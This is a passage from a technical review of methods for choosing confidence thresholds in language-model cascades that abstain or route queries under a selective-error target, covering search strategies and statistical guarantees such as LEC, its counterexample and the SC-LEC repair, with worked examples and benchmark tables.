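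In the example of ten queries with wrong answers in fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth place, suppose the error target is 15%. The sum is −0.60 after four answers, +0.25 after five, +0.10 after six, −0.05 after seven and +0.80 after eight. Accepting up to four answers or exactly seven therefore meets the target. Binary search tests five, where the error is 20%, discards all looser thresholds and ends at four, so finding seven requires a scan of all the candidates.

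He and colleagues could avoid part of this scan. For a fixed first threshold, making the second stricter never increases their error, so the acceptable second thresholds form one unbroken range. This holds because they count errors as a share of all documents and treat the large model's decisions as correct by definition. Selective error is a share of only the answers given, so it can rise when a stricter threshold for B removes right answers along with wrong ones.

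### Exact search for two models

To route between two models, Wang and colleagues choose the pair of thresholds with the highest coverage among those that pass a test on the calibration set. The test adds up Z − αS over the queries, which is the same running sum applied to the whole system, and abstentions add nothing. The total must be −1 or less, rather than zero or less, because the statistical guarantee needs a margin.

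A program can find the best pair without checking each one from scratch:

1. Sort the queries once by A's score and once by B's score.
2. Let A accept nothing, so that the sum starts at zero.
3. Go through the queries in order of B's score, skip those that A has accepted, and update the sum. Wherever the sum passes the test, compare the number of answers with the best so far.
4. Let A accept its next query, update A's part of the sum and repeat step 3.

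If several queries have the same score, the program must add all of them before testing the sum. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and the n + 1 scans together take about n². For 1,000 queries, the scans make about a million updates instead of a billion.

For the thousand-query example at an 8% target, the scans give these sums:

| A accepts | B accepts nothing | B accepts low scores | B accepts everything |
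|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | −4 | +170 |
| low scores | −12 | +2 | +144 |
| low and middle scores | +39 | +56 | +150 |
| everything | +215 | +215 | +215 |

Only two of the pairs that give any answers pass the test. In each, one model accepts only low scores and the other model accepts nothing. The pair that uses A gives 400 answers, and the pair that uses B gives 550. They are not neighbours in the table, so a path between them that changes one threshold at a time must go through either the +2 pair, which fails the test, or the pair that answers nothing.

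With M models, the program lists every combination of the first M − 1 thresholds and scans the last, which takes about n^M steps. Skipping combinations that cannot be the best can make this much faster. Bouchard ran an exact search for cascades that always answer and have a spending limit. Bouchard's program dropped any group of combinations that was already over the limit and skipped changes to thresholds that no query reached. In a timing test with 527 to 999 calibration queries, searching every sequence of up to four models took 0.4 to 18 seconds, depending on the benchmark. A four-model cascade of this kind has three thresholds, as many as a three-model system with abstention.

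A similar rule works for an error target. When A accepts low and middle scores in the example, it makes 95 errors in 700 answers. B would get 165 of the remaining 300 queries right. Even if B answered only those 165, selective error would be 95/865, or 11.0%, so the program can skip that whole row when the target is 8%.

An exact search finds the best thresholds for the calibration queries, but these may not be the best for new queries. With more thresholds to adjust, the search is more likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Allowing Bouchard's search to use more than two models could not lower accuracy on the calibration set, but it did not improve average accuracy on new queries in 118 of 135 comparisons. Overfitting explains only part of this. Even when Bouchard chose and evaluated thresholds on the same queries, a third model raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points at any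 budget.

### Quantile grids

A grid search tries L settings per threshold, so M thresholds give L^M combinations. The settings are usually quantiles of the recorded scores, such as the scores that admit 2.5%, 5% and 7.5% of queries, because scores bunch together and evenly spaced values would work badly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o mini's score indicated complete certainty on 45.7% of queries. No grid can separate those queries, since they all have the same score.

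He and colleagues used up to 32 settings for the first threshold and 64 for the second, which gives at most 2,048 pairs. For cascades without abstention, Zellinger and Thomson used 40 settings per threshold, which gives 40 combinations for two models and 2,560,000 for five.

The main weakness of a grid, apart from its growth with M, is that the best thresholds may lie between grid points. With 1,000 queries and 40 evenly spaced quantiles, neighbouring settings differ by about 26 queries. At a strict error target the whole acceptable range may be narrower than that. *ACTIS* (2026), a method for filtering documents with two thresholds on a cheap score, spaces the grid unevenly for this reason. Its lower threshold has evenly spaced quantiles, because the errors it causes are spread over a wide range of scores. Small shifts in the upper threshold matter most near the top of the scale, so its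 grid is finer there. Point i of K lies at the quantile

The formula is 1 − (1 − (i − 1)/(K − 1))^κ, where N is the number of scores and κ is the larger of log N / log K and 1.

With N = 1,000 and K = 40, κ is about 1.87, and the steps shrink from about 47 queries at one end to one query at the other. For routing by uncertainty under a strict target, the smallest steps should be at the lowest scores.

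The program can also combine a grid with the exact scan. For each combination of grid settings for all models except the last, it scans every score of the last model, so the last threshold is exact for that combination. With four models, 1,000 queries and 40 settings for each of the first three models, this takes about 64 million updates, compared with a trillion for the full search.

### Changing one threshold at a time

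Coordinate search holds all thresholds but one fixed, scans that one for its best setting, and then moves to the next. It repeats the cycle until no threshold change improves the result. A full cycle takes about M × n updates once the scores are sorted, so the method needs little computation even with many models.

However, the search can stop far from the best combination. Suppose it starts with A accepting low scores and B accepting nothing, which gives 400 answers. Loosening either threshold exceeds an 8% target, giving 8.3% if B accepts low scores, 13.6% if A accepts middle scores as well as low ones, and more for the other settings. Making A stricter leaves no answers. The search therefore stops at 400 answers, although B alone would give 550.

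Finer scores do not remove this problem. Coverage can rise only if at least one threshold loosens. If loosening either threshold alone would miss the target, the search has to stop, even when loosening one and tightening the other would let the system answer more queries. There may be many such stopping points along the edge of the acceptable region, and where the search ends depends on where it started.

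Bouchard's local search deals with this by changing two thresholds together, based on Bouchard's condition for the best thresholds under a spending limit. At each threshold, the search uses up to 100 calibration queries with nearby scores to estimate the gain in accuracy per unit of additional cost. Where this ratio is low, it moves the threshold by 1%, 5% or 20% of the model's distinct scores so that fewer queries are passed on. Where the ratio is high, it moves the threshold so that more are passed on. It keeps the two changes only if measured accuracy improves, or stays the same at lower cost. The search also restarts from several points.

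Averaged over budgets, this local search came within 0.07 percentage points of the exact optimum on the calibration sets. On new queries it did slightly better than exact search in all 20 comparisons, by up to 0.12 points, though the two sets of thresholds did not cost the same to run. So the small loss on the calibration sets seems harmless. For sequences of up to three models, local search took about 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as exact search. With up to four models, it was almost four times as fast on three benchmarks but slower on the other two. There is little reason to use it for one or two thresholds.

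For an error target, the equivalent move is to tighten one threshold so that it lets through fewer errors, and loosen another, which can then let through more. In the example, a single step turns A off and lets B accept low scores.

### A penalty in place of the error target

The operator can also drop the error target during the search and instead minimise the total penalty L = E[Z] + c(1 − E[S]), where c is the penalty for abstaining. The operator solves this for a range of values of c and, among the solutions that meet the error target, keeps the one with the highest coverage.

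No pair is forbidden during the search, so the search can pass through pairs that break the target. With c = 0.137, the total penalty over the 1,000 queries is 102.2 when only A accepts low scores. Letting B accept them too lowers the penalty to 101.95, and then turning A off lowers it to 101.65. Coordinate search, which stopped at 400 answers under the 8% target, now reaches 550.

This works only for c between about 0.133 and 0.14. Steps of 0.05 would miss that range, going from 400 answers at 0.10 to 650 at 0.15, which is over the target. Binary search is safe here if the program finds the true minimum for each c, because neither the coverage nor the selective error of that minimum falls as c rises.

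The penalty method misses some combinations because they are not the minimum for any c. On a plot of wrong answers against answers given, the solutions for all values of c lie on the lower convex hull, the curve formed by a string stretched tight beneath the points. A alone on low and middle scores gives 700 answers with 95 wrong. The neighbouring points on the hull are 650 answers with 54 wrong and 800 with 120 wrong, and the line between them passes through 76 wrong at 700 answers. Since 95 is above that line, the penalty method never selects this pair. It is still the best pair at an error target of 14%, where the penalty method would return 650 answers instead of 700.

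With many queries and finely graded scores, the gaps along the hull are often small. Bouchard measured a related trade-off between accuracy and cost for one representative pair of models per benchmark. The largest distance between the measured curve and its hull was typically 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and much of that appeared to be noise. An operator can check for a loss by running an exact or grid search near the penalty method's solution.

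### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is designed for cases where each setting takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the settings tried so far. The model predicts the result of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula then uses the prediction and its uncertainty to choose the next setting, balancing promising areas against unexplored ones. The program evaluates that setting, updates the model and repeats.

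With several goals, such as low error and low cost, the usual aim is to find the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on every goal at once. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* that finding the whole front wastes evaluations. Some of its settings meet the error limit but perform poorly on the other goal, and others have almost no chance of meeting the limit. Evaluating these leaves few evaluations for settings that are likely to meet the limit and perform well on the other goal.

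Their guided version first defines a region of interest around the error limit, with boundaries based on the amount of data and the required confidence. It then searches for the part of the front inside that region and tests the results statistically on separate data. A common way to choose the next setting is by how much it would add to the hypervolume, which is the volume of outcomes, measured from a fixed reference point, that at least one setting found so far would beat. The experiments covered tasks such as fair classification and pruning large networks, where a single evaluation can require retraining a model.

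When thresholds are tuned on recorded scores, each evaluation takes a fraction of a second, and fitting the statistical model for Bayesian optimization can take longer than the evaluation it saves. Zellinger and Thomson left Bayesian optimization out of their runtime comparison because it took 10 to 1,000 times longer. *QTALE* (2026), which tunes thresholds for skipping layers inside a single language model, compared grid search with evolutionary and Bayesian methods. The latter two often found thresholds that gave slightly higher accuracy, but grid search remained competitive when calibration time was included. Bayesian optimization makes more sense if the operator is also tuning something that requires new model runs, such as the prompt or the number of sampled answers.

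### One cutoff for all models

Another approach replaces the M thresholds with one. The operator converts each model's score to an estimated chance of error, for example by logistic regression, and applies the same cutoff to all models. This cutoff has at most M × n + 1 settings, which a program can scan directly.

In the thousand-query example, the chance of error is 5.0% for A's low scores, 7.3% for B's low scores, 25% for A's middle scores, 46.7% for B's high scores and 66.7% for A's high scores. As the common cutoff rises, it admits these groups in that order:

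| Common cutoff of at least | Answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 400 | 5.0% |
| 7.3% | 650 | 8.3% |
| 25% | 800 | 15.0% |
| 46.7% | 1,000 | 23.0% |
| 66.7% | 1,000 | 29.5% |

At an 8% target, the best choice on the list gives 400 answers, because the list does not include the option of using B alone. The estimated chances of error are already correct in this example, so calibrating each model better on its own would not help. The common cutoff does not account for the option of passing a query from A to a better model, which is a reason to set a stricter cutoff for A. It also uses B's error rate over all queries, although B receives only those that A rejected.

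He and colleagues describe a related shortcut in an earlier system, Task Cascades, which assembles a cascade, then moves all its thresholds together along a fixed sequence and stops at the first combination that fails a statistical test. *CascadeFilter* compares threshold pairs instead. It was more accurate than Task Cascades in all 13 of their test settings, averaging 93.8% compared with 90.0%. The two systems also differ in how they select passages and compute scores, so these figures do not show how much the wider threshold search contributed.

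### Zellinger and Thomson's probabilistic model

Zellinger and Thomson replace the recorded data with a smooth statistical model of the scores, then use that model to optimise the thresholds. Their cascades always answer, and the objective combines error with cost. The scores are confidences, so a language model answers when its score is above its threshold. The method has five steps.

Logistic regression converts each model's raw confidence p, a token probability, into an estimated chance that the model is right. For multiple-choice questions, p is the highest probability among the options, and for other tasks it is a form of P(True). Raw values cluster near 1, so the method first spreads them out. For multiple-choice questions, it transforms p to log(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.98 and 0.99 into 3.9 and 4.6. It uses a similar transformation for other tasks. Together, the transformations reduced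 the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy by 28.2%.

The distribution of a single model's scores is called its marginal distribution. The method represents it as a mixture of two beta distributions (flexible curves on a bounded interval), plus separate lumps of probability at the lowest and highest scores. These lumps represent queries for which the model's score indicates complete certainty.

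**Linking neighbouring models.** A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from their marginal distributions. If u and v are the shares of queries on which each model scores at or below its threshold, the copula C(u, v) gives the share on which both do. The method uses the Gumbel copula:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

The parameter θ equals 1/(1 − τ), where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' scores. If τ is 0.5, so that θ is 2, and each model rejects 40% of queries, then both reject 27% of all queries under the copula, compared with 16% if the models were independent. In a system with abstention, 27% would be the abstention rate.

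The method assumes that only the immediately preceding model matters (a Markov assumption), so five models need only four dependence parameters. The chance that the cascade is right is a sum with one term per model. Each term is the chance that a query reaches the model, multiplied by the average of the model's estimated chance of being right, counting only answers above its threshold and given that the previous model rejected the query. Computing the sum takes time proportional to the number of models.

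The resulting formula is differentiable, so a standard gradient-based optimizer (L-BFGS-B) can minimise error plus λ times cost. The program repeats this, raising λ by 25% to 100% each time. Where neighbouring solutions have very different thresholds, it averages them to add a solution in between.

Zellinger and colleagues later extended the method to cascades in which every model can abstain, and added a penalty for abstention. A cascade of three models then has five thresholds, and a grid with 40 settings for each threshold would have about 102 million combinations.

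#### Results against grid search

Zellinger and Thomson tested all 26 possible cascades of two or more models from a set of five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. On each of six benchmarks, they fitted the method on about 300 queries and tested it on about 1,000 in most cases. They measured the area under the curve of error against cost. A 1% reduction in this area means roughly 1% fewer errors at the same cost.

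| Comparison | Training queries | Reduction in area against grid search | Against Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cascades | about 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Three or more models | about 300 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Five models | about 300 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Three or more models | at most 30 | 5.6% | 10.2% |

These gains are relative and fairly small. A 2% reduction would lower a 20% error rate to 19.6%. For two models the methods performed about equally, and Zellinger and Thomson recommend plain grid search in that case. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, grid search was 1.6% better with at most 30 training queries than the copula method.

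Overfitting seems a more likely reason for grid search's weaker results on long cascades than the one Zellinger and Thomson give, which is that good threshold combinations are hard to find by trial and error. Their grid search evaluated every combination on its grid, so it did not overlook any of them on the training data, and the gap grew when there were fewer training queries. If overfitting is the cause, the main benefit of the copula method is that its few parameters make it less likely to fit noise, and this advantage should shrink as the calibration set grows. The copula method would still be faster, because the runtime of grid search grows exponentially with the number of models.

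#### If the assumed dependence is wrong

The statistical model fitted the data only approximately. A test rejected the Gumbel copula for 1.7% of the Llama pairs, fewer than chance would produce, but for 22.2% of the pairs of Qwen and OpenAI models. The Markov assumption also fitted better within one model family, though even there earlier models often carried some information that the immediate predecessor did not. The method's advantage over grid search tended to be smaller where the fit was worse, and a poorly fitting copula appeared to matter more than poorly fitting marginal distributions.

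The form of the copula matters most when rejections are rare. Under the Gumbel copula, models agree more closely at high confidence than at low confidence. With θ = 2, it predicts that 6.2% of queries are in the most confident tenth for both models, but only 3.9% are in the least confident tenth for both. If the real pattern were the reverse and each model rejected its least confident tenth, the system would abstain on 6.2% of queries instead of the predicted 3.9%.

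The formula can be wrong even with the right copula, because it assumes that a model's estimated chance of being right stays correct after the previous model has rejected the query. This ignores part of the selection effect. In the thousand-query example with both models accepting low scores, the formula would apply B's overall error rate of 7.3% and predict about 18 errors from B instead of 34. It would then predict a selective error of 5.9%, well below an 8% target, when the actual figure is 8.3%.

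More calibration data does not correct these errors, because they come from the form of the statistical model. Zellinger and Thomson advise comparing the fitted distributions, copulas and rank correlations with plots of the data before using the thresholds. An operator with an error target should also apply the proposed thresholds to recorded queries and count the actual errors, which requires no new model calls.

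## Setting all thresholds under one limit on the system's error

The rule that the calibration sum of Z − αS must be −1 or less comes from Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC). *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes a proof that the method keeps selective error at or below the target on average. Three of the paper's seven authors and five others later published a counterexample to that proof. LEC is still a sensible way to choose thresholds, but its guarantee needs extra conditions, and the known repairs reduce coverage or require many more labelled queries.

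### From a ratio to a sum

Selective error is the ratio E[Z]/E[S], and both parts change whenever a threshold moves. LEC removes the division. As long as the system answers some queries,

E[Z]/E[S] ≤ α is equivalent to E[Z − αS] ≤ 0.

The operator doesn't know the true average, so LEC limits the sum over the calibration queries instead:

Σ (Zᵢ − αSᵢ) ≤ −1.

Among the threshold combinations that pass, LEC takes the one with the highest coverage, and if none passes, the system abstains on everything.

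The −1 is an allowance for the next query, which can add at most 1 − α to the sum. Equivalently, the number of errors plus one must not exceed α times the number of answers. At a 5% target, a set of 400 answers can include at most 19 errors, and a set with no errors must contain at least 20 answers to pass.

For the thousand-query example, the rule gives the following results for the pairs that had the highest coverage at each target:

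| Error target | Best pair | Sum of Z − αS | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 answers, 20 wrong | 20 − 20 = 0 | no |
| 8% | 550 answers, 40 wrong | 40 − 44 = −4 | yes |
| 10% | 650 answers, 54 wrong | 54 − 65 = −11 | yes |

Model A's answers have an error rate of 5%, exactly the target, which leaves no room for the allowance. No other pair passes, so LEC would abstain on every query with these coarse scores. Finer scores would let it drop a few of A's most uncertain answers and keep the rest.

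The rule for M models has the same form, and all M thresholds determine S and Z. Wang and colleagues say the main difficulty is searching over many thresholds, and they leave that problem open. Their experiments use at most two models because, they say, more models only add nested searches.

### An average over calibration sets

LEC's theorem gives a guarantee on average over both calibration sets and future queries, which is weaker than a guarantee for the thresholds a particular operator ends up with.

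Suppose the counts in the thousand-query example reflect the true rates, and many operators each draw a fresh calibration set of 1,000 queries with an error target of 8%. The threshold pair that accepts low scores from both models has a true error of 8.3%, but it passes the test by chance about one time in three. Otherwise LEC almost always picks B alone, with a true error of 7.3%, or A alone, with 5.0%. The average true error across operators is below 8%, as the theorem requires, but about a third of them run a system whose true error is above 8%.

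The average also gives more weight to calibration sets that lead to more answers, because E[Z] and E[S] are computed separately before the division. A guarantee for a single fitted system requires a different kind of test, one whose guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets.

When Wang and colleagues used only 500 of 10,000 questions for calibration, the error still met the target on average, but it varied more from one split to the next than with larger calibration sets.

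### Results for pairs of models

The main two-model experiments used about 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, with entropy over the answer options as the uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. Joint thresholds kept the average selective error within the target, but thresholds set separately for each model at the same target did not. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, separate thresholds also tended to miss the target, and their results were inconsistent across pairs of models.

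Joint thresholds added less coverage than a comparison with the weaker model suggests. At a 5% target, adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised coverage from the 20.3% of Qwen2.5-3B alone to 33.9%. But the Llama model alone answered 33.4%, so the pair gained only half a percentage point over the better single model. The average number of right answers that each system gave on the test half shows the same pattern at other targets:

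| Error target | Qwen 3B alone | Llama 8B alone | Pair | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 965 | 1,579 | 1,610 | 31 (2.0%) |
| 10% | 2,569 | 2,357 | 2,663 | 94 (3.7%) |
| 15% | 3,174 | 2,890 | 3,293 | 119 (3.7%) |
| 20% | 3,540 | 3,238 | 3,686 | 146 (4.1%) |
| 25% | 3,797 | 3,549 | 3,836 | 39 (1.0%) |
| 30% | 3,797 | 3,643 | 3,836 | 39 (1.0%) |

The pair gave slightly more right answers than either model alone at every target. The gain shrinks at loose targets because Qwen alone can answer nearly everything. The gains were smaller still when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the better single model throughout, was placed first: 21, 66, 92, 38, 4 and 4 right answers, or at most 2.6%.

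A much larger second model helped somewhat more. At a 5% error target, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model alone answered 50.7% of questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model alone answered 55.6%. Together they answered 57.1% and got 2,700 right, compared with 2,624 for the Llama model alone. At a 10% target, the pair got 3,469 right and the Llama model alone got 3,329.

The better reason to use such a pair is probably that the large model runs less often. At the 5% target, it has to run on the 56.2% of questions that Qwen's threshold rejects. That is a little over half as many calls as using it for every question, and coverage is slightly higher. Wang and colleagues describe 13.3% of questions as delegated to the large model, but that figure counts only the questions on which the system accepted its answer.

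LEC's advantage over more cautious methods was also uneven. With a single 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA and a 5% target, LEC accepted 71.9% of the model's right answers, while a method that uses exact upper confidence bounds to aim for a high-probability guarantee accepted 62.4%. With Qwen 7B and Llama 70B, however, the cautious method gave 2,703 right answers, three more than LEC, and ran Llama 70B on 60.2% of questions.

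### A counterexample with 25 calibration queries

The counterexample to LEC's theorem, by Wang and colleagues in the paper that introduces a repaired method called SC-LEC, uses one model whose uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whether an answer is right depends only on the band its score falls in:

| Score | Share of queries | Answers | Selective error with the threshold at the top of the band |
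|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | all right | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | all wrong | 50% |

The error target is 20%. Thresholds up to 0.125 meet it, and so do thresholds from 0.50 to 0.625.

With 25 calibration queries, a typical set has two or three queries in each of the first two bands and ten in each of the others. At the top of the third band, the sum is about 2.5 − 0.2 × 15 = −0.5, which fails the test. LEC therefore tends to give answers when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few wrong answers from the second band.

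Suppose the four bands contain 3, 1, 12 and 9 calibration queries. The sum is −2.2 after the third band. The first wrong answer in the last band raises it to −1.4, which passes, and the next raises it to −0.6, which fails. LEC therefore sets the threshold at the first wrong answer in that band, at a score of 0.64 on average. On the calibration set, 2 of 17 accepted answers are wrong (12%), but the true selective error at 0.64 is 21.9%. If the calibration set has too many wrong answers by chance, LEC usually abstains on every query. Abstentions add nothing to E[Z] or E[S], so they can't offset the sets that led to a loose threshold.

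Wang and colleagues calculated the average exactly by enumerating all 3,276 ways 25 queries can fall into four bands. LEC finds an acceptable threshold for 46% of calibration sets. Averaged over all sets, coverage is 26.0% and selective error is 20.8%, above the 20% target. A simulation with 500,000 calibration sets gives matching results. The calculation follows the published algorithm, which places the threshold on a recorded score. The published formula, read literally, places it at the next recorded score up, which raises the error to 25.0%.

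The excess is only 0.8 percentage points, and it came from a search through 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. The counterexample disproves the theorem as stated, but it does not establish how often LEC misses its target in ordinary use.

Tests of LEC on 60 combinations of four Qwen models, three sets of questions and five error targets give some evidence on whether selective error stays within its target. Pooled over 100 random splits, selective error was above the target in 21 of the 60 combinations. The whole 95% interval was above the target in only four, all on TriviaQA. The largest miss was an error of 7.3% at a 5% target, where the system answered 2.6% of the questions.

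### The step that fails

LEC's proof uses exchangeability to replace the expected value of Z − αS for the next query with the average over all n + 1 queries, meaning the n calibration queries and the next one. In the sum behind that average, the calibration queries contribute at most −1 by construction and the next query adds less than 1, so the total cannot be positive.

The replacement would be valid if the thresholds were fixed in advance, but LEC chooses them to make the calibration sum low, without using the next query. Calibration queries therefore look better under the fitted thresholds than a new query does on average, even though all the queries are exchangeable.

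Conformal risk control, an established method for limiting an average loss, solves this problem when the loss is monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it. The proof uses a hypothetical threshold fitted to all n + 1 queries, which treats them alike. The threshold fitted to the calibration queries, with an allowance for the worst possible next query, is always at least as strict as the hypothetical one, so its loss is no higher. Z − αS is not monotone, because tightening a threshold can remove right answers, and each one removed raises the sum by α.

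The two-model theorem also fails, although the published counterexample has only one model. The theorem's proof makes the same replacement with the sums for a pair of models, and a one-model system is a special case of a two-model system. The counterexample extends to two models by adding one that is always wrong and gives every query the same score. The second model's threshold can only accept everything or nothing. Accepting everything can pass the test only if the first model would also pass while answering every query alone, so the second model never increases coverage, and using the first model alone is always among the best solutions. The theorem covers any best solution, so its guarantee would also cover the one-model system, which has 20.8% error.

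A simple fix used elsewhere makes each query's loss monotone by replacing it with its worst value at any stricter threshold. This doesn't work for selective error because abstaining, the strictest option, gives Z − αS = 0. A right answer would therefore count as zero instead of −α, so the sum could never fall below zero and the system would have to abstain on everything.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

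*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases a guarantee on stability, meaning how little the fitted thresholds depend on any one query. The loss is Z − αS + α, which is 0 for a right answer, α for an abstention and 1 for a wrong answer. The argument compares two averages of this loss over the same n + 1 queries. In the first, the reference, the thresholds are fitted to all n + 1 queries. In the second, the loss on each query is computed with thresholds fitted to the other n.

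The second average has the same expected value as the loss on a new query, because under exchangeability each of the n + 1 queries is equally likely to be the new one. If this average exceeds the reference by at most β in expectation, and the reference's expected loss is at most α − β, then the system's expected loss is at most α. For conformal risk control with a monotone loss, β is zero, which gives the earlier guarantee.

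For one model that answers or abstains, Angelopoulos proves that

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

is large enough. K is the furthest that the threshold moves, counted in queries, when one query is left out. With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration queries and an average K of 3, β is about 0.005.

K can be large when separate ranges of thresholds meet the target. In the earlier example of ten queries, where the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth answers are wrong, a 15% target and a limit of zero on the sum put the threshold at the seventh query. Removing the first query moves the threshold back to the fourth. The counterexample to LEC also has acceptable thresholds on both sides of a band of wrong answers.

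The average value of K is unknown in practice, so Angelopoulos estimates β directly by resampling the calibration set with replacement and repeating the comparison on each resample. For an image classifier on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among the accepted answers, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. The theorem behind the corrected method is sound, but no one has yet proved that such an estimate of β is large enough, so the method lacks a complete guarantee.

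### Why slack grows at low coverage

An excess β in the expected loss becomes a larger excess in selective error. If E[Z − αS] ≤ β and coverage is r, dividing both sides by r gives

selective error ≤ α + β/r.

With β = 0.006, the possible excess is 0.75 percentage points at 80% coverage, 2 points at 30% and 12 points at 5%. Strict targets usually mean low coverage, so the possible excess tends to be largest when the operator most wants to limit error. LEC's worst result on TriviaQA fits this pattern, with an excess of 2.3 points at 2.6% coverage, which corresponds to only 0.0006 in expected loss per query.

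A corollary by Angelopoulos gives a lower bound of 1 − α − β on the accuracy of accepted answers, without dividing by coverage. Wang and colleagues point out that the limit on expected loss alone does not imply this bound. To keep selective error at or below α, the expected value of Z − αS must be zero or less.

### A grid fixed in advance

Another approach limits how much the fitting can exploit chance patterns by restricting it to a fixed list of m candidates. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is then at most α + D, where

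D = √(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · log(2m))).

Applied to selective error, their selection rule requires the calibration sum of Z − αS to be at most −(1 − α), which is almost the same as LEC's rule. The proof assumes that the queries are independent and come from one source, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and that the list of candidate thresholds does not depend on the calibration data. LEC's candidates do not meet the second condition because they are the calibration scores, but an operator could instead use quantiles of the scores from a separate set of queries, which need no labels.

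The theorem places no conditions on how the loss changes along the list, so the candidates can just as well be combinations of several thresholds in a fixed order. With L settings for each of M thresholds, m is L^M and log m is M log L. The excess therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of thresholds, and the number of labelled queries needed for a given excess grows roughly in proportion to it. With 40 settings per threshold:

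| Thresholds | Combinations | D with 10,000 queries | Queries needed for D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.016 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.021 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.025 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 0.029 | 82,000 |

These limits are on expected loss, so dividing by coverage weakens them. With two models, 10,000 labelled queries, a 5% error target and 50% coverage, the theorem guarantees only that selective error is below about 9.3%.

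Aldirawi and colleagues also show that a better proof could not remove the dependence on log m for this selection rule. For a list of any size above three, with enough calibration data and log m no larger than n, the rule exceeds the target on some distributions by at least a constant times √(log m / n). A different selection rule might do better.

To remove the excess, the operator can aim for α − D instead of α. This works only if the last candidate on the list, which the system falls back on when nothing passes, has a true expected loss of at most α − D. Abstention has a loss of exactly α, so the operator instead needs a set of thresholds already known to beat the target by at least D. Such a set may not exist. With 100 candidates and 1,000 queries, D is 0.056, so a 5% target would require a loss below zero, which no thresholds can have.

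In an object-detection experiment, Aldirawi and colleagues compared the versions with and without the correction D over 3,000 random splits of the data. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections, and the limit was 0.33. Without the correction, the average test loss was close to the limit, but the loss exceeded the limit in about 48% of splits. Subtracting D reduced that share to about 1%, although the experiment did not show that the fallback threshold was safe enough for the exact guarantee.

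### SC-LEC's safe anchor

SC-LEC, short for Stability-Compensated Linear Expectation Control, obtains the safe threshold from data and then searches only a short distance beyond it. Wang and colleagues developed it for one model. Its more effective version, SC-D, works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled queries at random into groups for selection, certification and calibration.
2. Use the scores in the selection group to list 20 candidate thresholds.
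3. On the certification group, compute an upper confidence bound on E[Z − αS] for each candidate. A candidate passes if its bound is below zero, and its margin η is the distance below zero. The candidate with the largest margin becomes the anchor.
4. Use η to calculate h, the number of calibration scores that the search may go beyond the anchor.
5. On the calibration group, check the anchor and the next h scores. Choose the loosest threshold with a sum of zero or less, and abstain on everything if there is none.

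The limit on the search is

(1 − α) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η · (1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself fails the check in step 5. The right side, divided by n + 1, is the reserve that the anchor provides on an average query. The left side is the most that the extra answers can cost. A new query falls among the first h scores beyond the anchor with a probability of at most h/(n + 1), and accepting it adds at most 1 − α. The reserve covers this cost even if every extra answer is wrong.

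In one run with Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA at a 20% target, η was 0.0806 and there were 2,738 calibration queries, so the search could go 275 scores beyond the anchor. The other version, SC-S, uses the stability argument and must also keep a reserve on the calibration set, so it could go only 190 scores beyond the anchor.

With 95% confidence over the selection and certification data, SC-LEC keeps selective error, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α. In the remaining 5% of cases, a bad anchor can pass by chance. Including those cases raises the limit to α + (1 − α) · 0.05/r, where r is overall coverage.

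The table gives coverage and selective error at a 20% target, over 100 random splits:

| Questions and model | LEC | Anchor only | SC-S | SC-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 19.4% wrong | 58.9%, 5.6% wrong | 64.1%, 7.1% wrong | 67.2%, 8.0% wrong |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0%, 16.0% wrong | 67.3%, 5.4% wrong | 74.5%, 7.0% wrong | 77.5%, 7.8% wrong |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% wrong | 80.6%, 4.1% wrong | 87.1%, 6.0% wrong | 92.8%, 7.8% wrong |
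| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% wrong | 0.4%, 12.2% wrong | no answers | 0.4%, 12.2% wrong |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% wrong | 37.2%, 9.9% wrong | no answers | 39.0%, 10.4% wrong |

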